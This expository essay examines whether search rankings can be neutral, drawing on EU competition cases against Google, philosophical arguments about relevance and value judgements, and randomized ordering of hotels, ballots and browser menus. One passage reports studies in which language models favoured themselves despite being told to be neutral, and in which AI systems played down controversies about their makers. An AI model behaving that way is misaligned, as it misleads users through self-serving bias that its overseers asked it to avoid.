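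Google appealed a second time in January 2022, as Reuters reported in *Google launches fresh appeal to overturn $2.8 billion fine at top EU court* (2022). The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2024, almost fifteen years after Foundem's complaint. Lawsuits for damages are still pending in national courts. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna, a payments company that also runs a price-comparison service.

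### The Digital Markets Act and the 2026 decision

By the time the Shopping case ended, the EU had adopted a simpler rule. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to gatekeepers, large technology companies that the Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from favouring their own services over similar third-party ones, both in ranking and in collecting and indexing pages. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. Like the American rule on reservation systems, the article does not require the regulator to prove that anyone was harmed.

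The obligation has applied to Google since 7 March 2024, and on 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had been breaking it since that date. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two fines, €460 million for search and the rest for restrictions in Google's app store. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) is addressed to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

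Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, gives a detailed account of the 153-page text. Six of the nine services appear when people search for something to buy or visit: product listings, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The others are translation, sports information and games. For each, the Commission asked three questions:

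- Does Alphabet offer a service distinct from its search engine, and show it on the results page?
- Do third parties offer similar services that also appear there?
- Does Alphabet treat its own more favourably?

Most of the argument was about what counts as a distinct service. For purchases, the Commission treated a feature as a distinct service if users could filter and compare competing offers on the results page itself, with a view to a transaction. For other queries, it did so if the feature let users do something unrelated to searching the internet, such as playing the solitaire game, coded by Alphabet, that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire".

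The source of the material also led the Commission to hold that Alphabet's sports panel is not search output. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Alphabet fills the panel mostly with data licensed from a selected group of suppliers, while sports sites such as Kicker.de and lequipe.fr appear as conventional results.

Alphabet replied that the law defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers. It argued that a service must search all websites to qualify as a search engine, but that this requirement does not limit what the service may show. It added that search engines have always helped buyers and sellers find each other, and that crawling the web is only one way to collect data and leaves known gaps in coverage and freshness. Alphabet also said that the Commission needed evidence of how users understand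 these panels. The Commission agreed that results can take any format but judged a panel's purpose by what it does, without surveying users.

The Commission's case seems strongest on hotels and shopping, where the panels serve much the same purpose as the comparison sites listed below them. Its argument about where the data comes from is weaker, because a football score still answers a search when Google has paid for the data, and licensed data may be more accurate than what a crawler finds.

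Once the Commission had decided that the services were distinct, unequal treatment was fairly easy to show. The lodging panel has an interactive map, a calendar, a guest selector and a list of up to four places to stay. Competing services have no comparable link to their own maps anywhere on the page. Google had let comparison sites appear in enhanced boxes since March 2024, but its product panel also opens a preview with prices, ratings and return policies, and has a dedicated tab at the top of the page. Ranking in this sense includes size, pictures and buttons as well as order, which is broader than what the airline rules had to deal with.

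The fine was about 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's worldwide turnover in 2025. The maximum was 10 per cent, or roughly 35.6 billion euros. The Commission counted the decision's place among the first under the Act as a mitigating factor. The order to stop probably matters more to Google than the fine. It gave the company 60 days to comply, after which the Commission can seek payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

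The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results, or AI Mode, in which users converse with the search engine. According to the European Commission, Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to both, and talks continue. Rijo thinks the reasoning could extend to them, especially the test based on sources, but this is uncertain. A Frankfurt court read the idea of a separate product narrowly when it dismissed a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview.

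Google said on the day of the decision that it was considering an appeal. It announced an appeal on 29 September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* describes this as a challenge to separate requirements, also issued in July, that Google share data with other search engines and open Android to rival AI services. An appeal against the search decision would not suspend Google's duty to comply with it.

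### Does a ban on self-preferencing need a correct order?

A regulator can enforce much of the ban without knowing what the right order would be. Suppose price and battery life don't settle which of two laptops, A or B, should rank higher, and a marketplace that makes B ranks it first. The regulator can ask whether B would still have ranked first if another company had made it. If not, the marketplace has broken the rule, even though an independent site could have published the same order without doing anything wrong.

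So the ban is stricter than a ban on putting worse products above better ones. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the marketplace's financial interest may neither override the aim of the ranking nor supplement it. The marketplace has to choose between A and B in some other way, which the ban doesn't specify.

Imagining a change of owner will not catch everything. Google could rank hotel services by how quickly their prices load on its own page, which would probably favour its own service, and apply that criterion to everyone. To object, a regulator would have to argue that Google gives loading speed more weight than travellers do. American officials had to make the same kind of judgement about weights with Apollo. The Commission mostly avoided such judgements in 2026 by concentrating on things that rivals could not obtain at all, like the map and the tab, so it didn't have to claim that Kicker.de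 covers football better than Google does.

The ban protects only similar services, so applying it still requires some judgement about users. To determine whether a hotel comparison site is similar to Google's lodging panel, someone has to decide which features matter. The Commission compared what the services do and did not ask whether users treat them as substitutes. This comparison requires much less than a complete ranking.

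The ban also does not specify how prominent Google's and its rivals' services should be. The Commission allowed Google either to give similar services the same prominence or to remove the prominence of its own. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the company would have to "strip away" instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) pairs this complaint with competition lawyer Thomas Höppner's reply to a similar argument Google made in 2025. Höppner said that nothing in the Act forces Google to remove such features and that Google had chosen to do so.

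Höppner appears to be right on the law. Google did have evidence that users disliked its earlier changes, citing a survey of 5,000 European consumers in which 60 per cent said they had to search for longer than before the Act. But this is evidence only about the changes Google made, and it might have made different ones instead.

If the panels stay and are opened to rivals, someone has to choose which rivals appear in them. In early 2026 Google was preparing to test a design that would show the top-ranked competing hotel, flight and restaurant search services by default, so Google's own ranking would determine which rivals benefited.

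Google's rivals also compete with one another. A hotel wants travellers to book on its own website, while a comparison site wants them to visit its pages first. The hospitality technology company Mirai found that, after Google changed its pages to comply with the Act, hotels in the affected countries lost 30 per cent of their clicks and 36 per cent of their direct bookings, relative to markets outside the Act. *Google Fails To Resolve EU Search Dispute, Faces Major Antitrust Risk* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that a Google lawyer, Oliver Bethell, wrote in March 2026 that "competing interests continue to pull us in different directions". The conflict is real, although it suits Google to point to it. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed it in the *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER, and added that the central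 issue was still how compliance would work in practice. Google owns neither the hotels nor the comparison sites, so it could put either group first without favouring itself.

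## A search for "hurricane": the argument that relevance cannot settle the order

Adam Raff asked for search results based only on relevance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google already ranks neutrally, by working out what is most relevant to the words someone types. Raff and Pichai disagree about Google's conduct but accept the same standard. Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine could meet it, however honest its owner.

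His definition of neutrality starts from a thing's purpose. A tour guide's job is to show visitors the local sights. A guide who keeps taking them to shops that pay a commission is not doing the job neutrally, because the guide's own income has influenced the route. Many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, so by the same test they do not copy neutrally, although few people would want them to. In both cases an external value, one that is not part of the purpose, affects the result.

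Applied to search, the argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine aims to give relevant results, so it is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects the order.
2. Relevance has several dimensions. They include aboutness (whether a page concerns the subject itself), salience (how much people already discuss what it covers), similarity (whether it covers related subjects) and informativeness (how much it tells the reader about any of these).
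3. One page can be better on some dimensions and worse on others. Saying which is more relevant overall then requires weights.
4. No set of weights is privileged. Nothing in the idea of relevance makes one of them correct.
5. Relevance therefore leaves the order of some pages open, a condition called underdetermination.
6. The search engine has to put one of those pages first anyway, so some other value must help to decide, and the engine is not neutral.

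Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine finds two pages. One is detailed and covers how hurricanes form, the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense, and forest fires. The other is brief and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. Phillips-Brown gives no numbers, but invented scores can illustrate how the weights affect the order.

| Dimension | Detailed page | Brief page |
|---|---|---|
| Aboutness | 80 | 70 |
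| Salience | 20 | 90 |
| Similarity | 30 | 70 |
| Informativeness | 90 | 30 |

If all four dimensions count equally, the brief page wins 65 to 55. If informativeness counts for half and the other three share the rest equally, the detailed page wins 67 to 53. The order flips when informativeness passes about 36 per cent of the total weight.

The effect of equal weights depends on how someone has divided up relevance, so choosing them is not neutral. If we split informativeness into breadth and depth, give each page its earlier informativeness score on both, and weight all five dimensions equally, the detailed page now wins by 62 to 58, although neither page has changed.

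People who test search systems have faced the same problem. *Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX* (2005) discusses a testing project that judged relevance on two dimensions, exhaustivity (how fully a text covers a topic) and specificity (how closely it keeps to that topic). The paper proposes a much simpler definition of relevance. A single scale is easier to use, but assessors must then weigh coverage against focus themselves.

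The first step also needs some defence, because Google aims to make money too. If profit were part of the aim, ranking by profit would be neutral by definition. Phillips-Brown follows the philosopher Jessie Munton, who says that profit is not part of a search engine's task as such, even though the companies that run search engines pursue it. That is convincing for search engines, since most people agree on what they are for. It is less clear for a shop's list of its own products, which exists to sell as well as to inform.

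### Is one page more relevant after all?

The fourth step is the most contested. Many philosophers accept that two things can be incomparable in some quality, meaning that neither has more of it and they do not have it equally. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2023) argues that this never happens. Their view implies that if two pages are both the sort of thing that can be relevant, then either one is more relevant than the other or they are equally relevant.

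Part of their evidence is that anyone told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's would infer that Kyle's is better. If papers could be incomparable, this inference would sometimes fail, yet it seems perfectly safe. It also seems safe for "healthy", "beautiful" and other words that cover several dimensions.

A second argument is harder to resist. Suppose the two hurricane pages are incomparable, and an editor keeps making both slightly worse until one of them no longer counts as relevant. If they are still incomparable at that point, a relevant page is not more relevant than an irrelevant one, which is absurd. A defender of incomparability could say that it vanishes at the border of "relevant", but it would have to vanish again at the borders of "very relevant" and "extremely relevant", and nothing explains why it should. The question remains open, since Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply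 to arguments of this kind in *In defense of value incomparability*.

Dorr and colleagues argue that some pairs seem impossible to order because of vagueness. People are tempted to say that neither of the comedians George Carlin and Richard Pryor was funnier than the other, and that they were not equally funny either. Dorr and colleagues take this to mean only that none of the three possibilities *definitely* holds, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. They accept the odd consequence that one weighting of the dimensions is correct, and compare it to the equally odd idea that a single cent can separate a good career from one that is not good.

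If they are right, the fifth step fails as it stands. Relevance fixes an order, and an engine that happened to use the correct weights would rank by relevance alone. But its engineers would have no way to test whether they had found the correct weights. Google could choose the most profitable of the weightings that are not definitely wrong, and nobody could show that it had made a mistake. It may therefore be too strong to call neutral search impossible, but the practical difficulty is much the same.

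Everyone in this dispute agrees that some pairs are easy to compare. Phillips-Brown claims only that having several dimensions sometimes makes things incomparable. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the dominance rule, which put laptop B above laptop C, against supposed counterexamples. When someone searches for "LeBron James", the rule puts pages about the basketball player above Phillips-Brown's academic website.

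### What the searcher is trying to do

Perhaps the gap appears only because the example leaves out the person searching. When a priest asked the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. Two people could type the priest's question into a search engine, each with a different one of these purposes, and need quite different pages. An objector could conclude that the searcher's purpose always determines the weights.

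Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, and that some purposes fix the weights completely. But he imagines a child who searches for hurricanes out of curiosity, with no particular fact or aspect in mind. Her purpose of exploring does not determine whether a famous hurricane matters more to her than an explanation of how hurricanes form. One such searcher is enough to refute the objector. He suspects that many searches are partly exploratory, though his argument does not depend on this.

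Unlike the child, some users want something definite, and sometimes that closes the gap. A woman in Florida who types "hurricane" to find out whether she must leave home tonight needs the evacuation notice, and neither of the two pages helps her. But a teacher may want one page on how hurricanes form that is both thorough and short enough for ten-year-olds. Even this specific purpose does not determine how much thoroughness is worth giving up for a shorter page.

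Phillips-Brown extends his argument beyond search to a more serious case with a similar problem. American courts use programs to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial, based on the risk that they will commit a crime and the risk that they will not return to court. If one defendant is slightly more likely to offend and another slightly more likely to flee, a program that gives each a single score has to weigh one risk against the other. Even perfect predictions of both risks would not supply the weights, and the program's purpose can be definite without specifying them.

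The teacher might still have a trade-off rate without having stated it, and might choose at once if shown both pages. In that case, a fact about the teacher already settled the order, but the engine didn't have it. An engine that makes its best guess at that fact is not obviously bringing in an outside value, because it is still estimating what is relevant to this person. Phillips-Brown's argument applies in full only where no such fact exists, as with the child, or with people facing hard choices in their own lives.

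Guessing what a searcher wants also brings in values. Suppose a storm is approaching, and nine in ten people who type "hurricane" want general information while one in ten needs the evacuation notice. Ranking by the most common purpose puts an encyclopedia article first. But if missing the notice is a hundred times as bad as having to scroll past it, the notice should come first, because one person's loss of 100 outweighs the other nine's combined loss of 9. The figure of a hundred is a judgement about harm that click data alone will not supply.

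### Rudner's scientist

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Accepting either claim therefore involves a value judgement, and making that judgement is part of the scientist's work.

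Phillips-Brown presents his own argument as a parallel to Rudner's. In both, the aim (truth for the scientist, relevance for the search engine) does not settle what to do. More evidence about the belt buckles would narrow this gap for Rudner's scientist, but an engineer could know everything about the two hurricane pages and still not know which to put first.

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He said that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. A ranker following Jeffrey's advice would publish the scores without an overall order, as consumer magazines do, but a search engine with millions of pages has to choose which ones to show.

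Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists, by joining the profession, commit themselves to its standards of evidence, which leave no room for each scientist's own view of how serious a mistake would be. Search engineers could similarly adopt a common set of weights. This would usefully stop any one company from adjusting the weights to suit itself, but whoever wrote the standard would still have to choose them. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in the 2000s, takes the middle position that values may influence how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A scientist may demand more proof that a drug is safe because lives depend on it, but may not conclude that it is safe because the manufacturer would like it to be.

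### Why the argument does not excuse every bias

A search company accused of bias might answer, like the shop that put laptop C first, that outside values affect every ranking. Phillips-Brown replies that these values inevitably supplement relevance, by deciding the order of incomparable pages, but never have to override it.

Neither overriding nor supplementing relevance is wrong in itself. A search engine rightly overrides relevance when it returns no child abuse images to people looking for them. When someone types "suicide", pages that discuss methods may be incomparable in relevance with pages that try to dissuade the reader, and an engine that puts the second kind first supplements relevance with the value of preserving life. If relevance cannot settle the order, it makes sense to ask why the engine used this value rather than, say, advertising revenue, but not to complain that it supplemented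 relevance at all.

Phillips-Brown is answering the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote in 2014 that an accusation of bias implies an unbiased judgement of relevance, and that no such judgement is available. That claim is too general, because an unbiased judgement is plainly available in the LeBron James case. This helps critics of search engines only to the extent that their complaints concern similar cases.

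Safiya Noble's best-known finding, in *Algorithms of Oppression*, is that searches for "black girls" returned heavily sexualised results, even to people who were not looking for them. For a girl looking for games or books, those pages were irrelevant on any weighting, so the engine failed at its own aim of returning relevant results. Google could have said that the results reflected what most people who typed those words clicked on. Even if that were true, it would justify showing some of these pages to some searchers, but hardly a first page full of them to everyone. Google had changed the results by the time the book came out in 2018, so they were avoidable.

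Noble goes further and blames the advertising business and racism in the wider society. But one can show that the results were bad without establishing the cause. Careless engineering alone could produce such results, so a ranking can be free of external values and still treat people badly.

Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had objected in 2000 to an earlier step, the choice of candidates. Search engines then covered only a fraction of the web, and their crawlers (programs that find pages by following links) were more likely to find sites that many others linked to. Introna and Nissenbaum argued that this design favoured the wealthy and powerful. Their objection holds because, as Phillips-Brown notes, they showed that other designs would not have had this effect. Omission alone would not be grounds for complaint, since an engine with limited capacity has to leave something out. Their objection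 also concerns relevance, because an engine cannot rank a small charity's page by relevance if its crawler never found the page.

The hardest of these cases came in December 2016, when the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site, arguing that it did not. Google changed its ranking later that month. A page that gives the wrong answer does not help someone who wants to know whether the Holocaust happened, so putting it first was a failure by Google's own aim. Google could correct that failure without taking a political side.

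But some people who type that question are looking for Holocaust denial. Grimmelmann had made the same point about anti-Semitic sites, which some of Google's users want to read. For those users the Stormfront page is relevant, and an engine that hides it puts something else ahead of relevance, as German law requires in similar cases. Google could not tell the two groups apart from the words alone, so it had to decide which mistake was worse, misinforming a schoolchild or making a denier scroll further to find the page. This is the question Rudner raised, and although it is easy to answer here, the answer still depends on a value judgment.

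### Can neutrality be approximated?

Phillips-Brown thinks it is impossible to achieve what he calls global neutrality, in which no external value of any kind affects the order. Local neutrality excludes only one kind of value, such as party politics or the owner's financial interests, and he sees no obstacle to it. Pichai could truthfully say that Google does not try to help any party, though Google's weights might still help one by accident, as they did in the P Party case.

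Makers of AI models now make similar claims about their systems' answers. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), xAI describes its model Grok as an attempt at a "politically neutral" system. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no one can build such a system, because a moderate answer is itself a political position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to get closer to it.

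A model can, for example, refuse a political question, set out every reasonable view, or take a side and say so. It can give everyone the same answer or reflect each user's outlook. Fisher and colleagues rate eight such approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Refusing is fair and safe but useless to someone who wanted an answer. Setting out every reasonable view is fair and informative, but it can overwhelm the reader, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

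They also tested several models of the time, all since replaced. On disputed political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several views 99 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 per cent of its answers. On statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a straight answer, and they marked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet down for presenting several views in 69 per cent of cases. Deciding that human rights call for a straight answer and tax policy for a balanced one is a value judgement, though one most people would probably share, and the researchers themselves call their choices subjective. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead defines neutrality by the approval an answer receives, which still requires a judgement about whose approval has to balance.

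Phillips-Brown would doubt that a score for neutrality in general is worth having, since he thinks neutrality has no value of its own. Fisher and colleagues want neutrality for the sake of other things, chiefly people's freedom to make up their own minds, and those can come in degrees even if neutrality does not. The two positions are still close, because someone who cares about voters' independence can ask for local neutrality towards parties and test for it.

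Local neutrality may be possible but hard to achieve. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers told ChatGPT and Gemini, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, and instructed them to be neutral, or neutral and unbiased. The instruction did little to reduce the models' preference for themselves. *Corporate Loyalty* found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Even where the aim of answering a question leaves a choice open, it doesn't force a model to favour its maker, so a developer could in principle remove these failures.

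Of the eight techniques, having the model reflect each user's outlook comes closest to ranking by the user's own criteria. Fisher and colleagues rate it well for usefulness and control but badly for fairness and safety, because it may reinforce what people already believe. That objection is strong when someone asks whom to vote for, but much weaker when the surveyor wants a laptop that lasts all day, since a preference for battery life needs no correcting.

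## Putting options in random order: hotels, ballots and browser menus

If two pages can't be ranked by relevance, a search engine could order them at random. Random order favours neither page, so it looks like the neutral choice. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) uses it as the "neutral benchmark" for judging other ways to rank hotels. Governments also use it for ballots and for the menus from which people choose a web browser.

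### What position did to hotel searches

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order, though each list still included only hotels that matched the user's destination and dates. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu studied 166,036 searches from this period, covering 54,877 hotels in 788 destinations. About 31 per cent of the lists were in random order, and Expedia's algorithm had ordered the rest.

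Ordinary click records can't isolate the effect of position, because a good ranking puts the hotels people want at the top. In the random lists, a hotel's quality was unrelated to its position. Ursu checked this by comparing star ratings, reviews and prices across positions, and also checked that users were equally likely to get a random list at any time of day.

In these lists, each place further down cut the odds of a click by about 5 per cent. A hotel in first place had more than five times the odds of a click it would have had in last place, and its odds of a booking were higher by about the same factor. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. The order influenced which hotels people looked at, but apparently not what they thought of them after looking. Hotels at the bottom still lost bookings, since hardly anyone books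 a hotel without looking at it.

In Expedia's own lists, people who clicked on a higher hotel were also more likely to book it, probably because Expedia had put better hotels at the top. A researcher with only those lists might have concluded that the position itself made people more likely to book after clicking. *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each place down the list deters users about as much as a cost of $1.92 would, which is lower than the figures from earlier studies without random lists.

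The data cover only searches in which the user clicked on at least one hotel and did not re-sort or filter the list. On another travel site that Ursu used for comparison, 23 per cent of searches led to a click, and users sorted or filtered the results in 32 per cent. Sorting by price replaces the site's order, whether or not that order was random.

### What the lottery cost users

Greminger reanalysed the same data and found that a high position helps some hotels much more than others. Cheaper hotels gain more than expensive ones, and hotels that people like gain more than those they don't. This is because many people stop scrolling before the end, and a hotel below that point loses a booking only if the person would have chosen it. Random ordering therefore benefits some hotels more than others, even though each has the same chance of first place.

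An earlier draft of Greminger's paper uses a model of how people scroll, click and book to estimate how various orders would have compared with a random one. The last column shows the value to users of whatever they choose, including not booking, minus the effort of scrolling.

| Order | Bookings | Expedia's revenue | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +4.0% | +3.8% | +0.35% |
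| Best for users | +13.8% | +9.7% | +0.98% |
| Best found for revenue | +8.6% | +14.9% | +0.92% |
| Most expensive first | −5.0% | +3.7% | −0.78% |
| Worst for users | −11.9% | −8.5% | −1.25% |

On these estimates, the order that came closest to maximising Expedia's revenue gave users over 90% of the benefit they could have had, while random order gave them none. A company that ranks hotels for its own profit can therefore serve users better than random order does, because it earns nothing from hotels that nobody wants. But it can also serve them worse, since listing the most expensive hotels first would have earned Expedia more than random order and left users worse off.

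The March 2026 version of the paper again finds that the orders designed for users and for revenue both beat random order on all three measures. Researchers still disagree about how far users' interests coincide with revenue. Compiani and colleagues used the same data with a different model of search and found a substantial conflict between revenue and users' welfare. Greminger also counts only commissions on the room price and leaves out payments for sponsored positions, where a conflict seems most likely.

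### Ballots

Ballots are better suited to random ordering, because election officials are not supposed to help voters find the best candidate. Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down that practice and ruled out alphabetical order too. Officials now draw the letters of the alphabet at random and list candidates in that order, according to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*.

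The law requires officials to put each letter in an identical opaque capsule, shake the container and take the capsules out one by one. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the first name from the previous district moves to the bottom and the others move up one.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, compared candidates' vote shares in districts where they were listed first on the ballot with their shares elsewhere. The study covered 473 candidates in 80 races from 1978 to 2002. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points of the vote.

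| Candidate | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, the estimated effect of ballot order on Democrats and Republicans is indistinguishable from zero. Ho and Imai attribute this to familiar party labels, which save voters some of the effort of considering each candidate. In a primary, the candidates all share a label, so it doesn't help voters choose between them. Ho and Imai estimate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 per cent of the primaries.

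Voters often know even less about candidates for local office. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) examined more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021 and again found that candidates gained votes when the draw put them first.

Guidance from the Center for Civic Design (2025) repeats a much larger figure, that George W. Bush gained ten percentage points in the 2000 presidential election from being first on the ballot instead of last. The figure comes from California, and Ho and Imai show that it is almost certainly an accident of how the candidate order rotated across districts. With seven candidates, Bush came first in every seventh district, and those districts happened to have more registered Republicans. Registration, which officials recorded before anyone voted, follows nearly the same pattern as Bush's supposed gain. When Ho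 and Imai compared first place with all the other places, the gain shrank to about one point, which could easily be chance.

A single random draw for the whole state gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but only one gets the advantage. Rotation puts each candidate first in an equal share of districts, so most of the advantage cancels out when officials add up the votes. Rotation can't help a hotel site's users in the same way, because each traveller sees only one list.

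Even a fully random order of names does not remove every effect of a ballot's design. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* studied elections in which voters rank several candidates instead of choosing one. Some voters appear to fill in the form according to a visual pattern, so the layout can still affect the result.

### Browser menus

In January 2009 the European Commission objected to Microsoft bundling its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, which came with more than 90 per cent of new PCs. SCL's *Microsoft* (2010) reports that the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to offer Windows users a menu of the 12 most popular browsers. Microsoft had first proposed to list browsers alphabetically by maker. According to IT World Canada, several rivals attacked that plan because it would have put Apple's Safari first, though few Windows users had it. The final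 agreement required the five leading browsers to appear in random order each time the menu opened.

In February 2010 the Slovak technology site DSL.sk tested the browser menu and found that the order was not random. Internet Explorer came last half the time instead of one time in five, and Chrome appeared in the first three places more often than it should have, according to a passage from Rob Weir's *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (2010) in Linux Today. Some people suspected a trick and wondered whether Microsoft knew that users preferred the fifth place. Weir thought a programming error was more likely.

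Microsoft had used an ordinary sorting routine, which orders a list by comparing two items at a time, but made the result of each comparison random. This method cannot give five browsers equal chances. If the routine makes at most n coin tosses, the probability of any outcome is a whole number divided by 2^n, which can never equal one-fifth. The established method picks one of the five browsers at random for first place, then one of the remaining four for second place, and so on. Microsoft had corrected the menu by 6 March.

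The episode counts partly in favour of random order. Outsiders could detect the fault by opening the menu many times, because they knew how often each browser should appear in each position. Nobody can test a relevance ranking this way, because there are no agreed correct frequencies to compare it with.

The Digital Markets Act, the law under which the Commission fined Google in 2026, now requires similar menus. Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to ask people to choose a default from a list of the main available providers when they first use the gatekeeper's browser, search engine or virtual assistant. It does not prescribe the order of the list. In March 2024, Apple introduced an iPhone menu that showed up to twelve browsers in random order, most of them chosen by their downloads in each country.

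Putting options in random order does not remove bias in how they were chosen. In 2020 Google began to auction places on a menu of search engines for new Android phones in Europe. The menu showed Google and the winning bidders in random order, but a search engine that could not afford to bid had no chance of appearing. Google made the places free in 2021.

### Random among what?

Phillips-Brown claims that neutral search is impossible, and he rejects the objection that random order would achieve it. He imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to choose at random. It could draw from the six candidates or between the two parties.

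| Draw | Each Democrat | Each Republican | Any Democrat | Any Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among candidates | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Between parties | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

The first draw gives every candidate the same chance but makes a Republican interview twice as likely as a Democratic one. The second gives both parties the same chance but makes each Democrat twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. Since the parties have different numbers of candidates, no draw can give equal chances to both the candidates and the parties. The same choice arises for a search engine if each of the six has given an interview on a different website and the relevance of the pages can't be compared.

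California's lottery has this problem too, because officials draw letters rather than candidates. Suppose Adams, Clark and Cooper are running. Adams comes first whenever A is drawn before C, which happens half the time. Clark and Cooper split the other half, so each has a one in four chance of coming first. Rotation mostly corrects this, because each candidate then comes first in 26 or 27 of the 80 districts, whatever the draw.

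A search engine could pick a weighting at random instead of a page. With the two hurricane pages and the invented scores used earlier, if every combination of the four weights is equally likely, the detailed page comes first about 33 per cent of the time. If the engineers split informativeness in two, as before, and draw five weights in the same way, the figure rises to about 58 per cent.

Some groupings make more sense than others, but the reason comes from the purpose of the election or interview, not from the draw itself. Voters elect a person, so a draw among candidates suits a ballot. An editor who wants to give both parties a hearing has a reason to draw between parties. The grouping also affects how people behave. A draw among web pages would reward anyone who split one page into ten. A draw among website owners would remove that reward, but it would give a one-page blog the same chance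 as an encyclopedia.

A lottery can therefore achieve what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, towards candidates or towards parties. Somebody still has to decide which of these matters.

### The cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that anyone who arranges options for other people cannot avoid influencing their choices. They imagine the director of a city's school cafeterias, who finds that children's choices depend on where the food is placed. She could arrange it to make the children healthier, to earn the most money or to match what they would have chosen on their own, or she could arrange it at random. Thaler and Sunstein grant that random placement is neutral in one sense, but they object that children at some schools would eat worse than children at others.

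Some arrangement is unavoidable, because the food has to go somewhere, but how much it influences people varies. Ho and Imai could detect no effect of ballot order on votes for Democrats and Republicans in general elections, and Ursu found that hotel rankings had no effect on bookings after a click. Whoever chooses the arrangement can also reduce its influence, for instance by printing party labels on a ballot.

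Critics of nudging, including the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, reply that unavoidable influence differs from intended influence. If the director puts fruit first so that children will take it, she is steering them. If she orders the food by lot, the layout still affects what they eat, but nobody has used it to steer them toward a particular food. The distinction matters most when people have reason to distrust whoever sets the order. For example, the fact that some browser had to come first on Microsoft's menu did not justify letting Microsoft choose which one.

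This reply shows that the director can avoid steering the children, but not that she should. If she knows that putting fruit first would improve their diets and draws lots anyway, she is responsible for passing up the improvement. Saying she didn't choose the order is a weak excuse, because she chose the lottery. Whether steering is worse than passing up the improvement depends on how sure she is about what is good for the children, and on whether they or their parents would object.

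### When a lottery suits the ranker

Random order works well on ballots because officials should have no view about who deserves to win. It also works well on a short menu whose owner has a stake in the result, as long as people can read the whole menu and know roughly what they want. A browser menu is easier to read in full than to choose from, since many people have never heard of most of the browsers on it.

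Sites also have good reason to randomise a small share of their lists, because doing so helps them learn what people want. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director can't easily arrange the food to match what children would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the arrangement. Random lists partly solve this problem by separating an option's appeal from the effect of its position. They also make searching worse for the people who receive them, so a site should randomise no more lists than it needs to.

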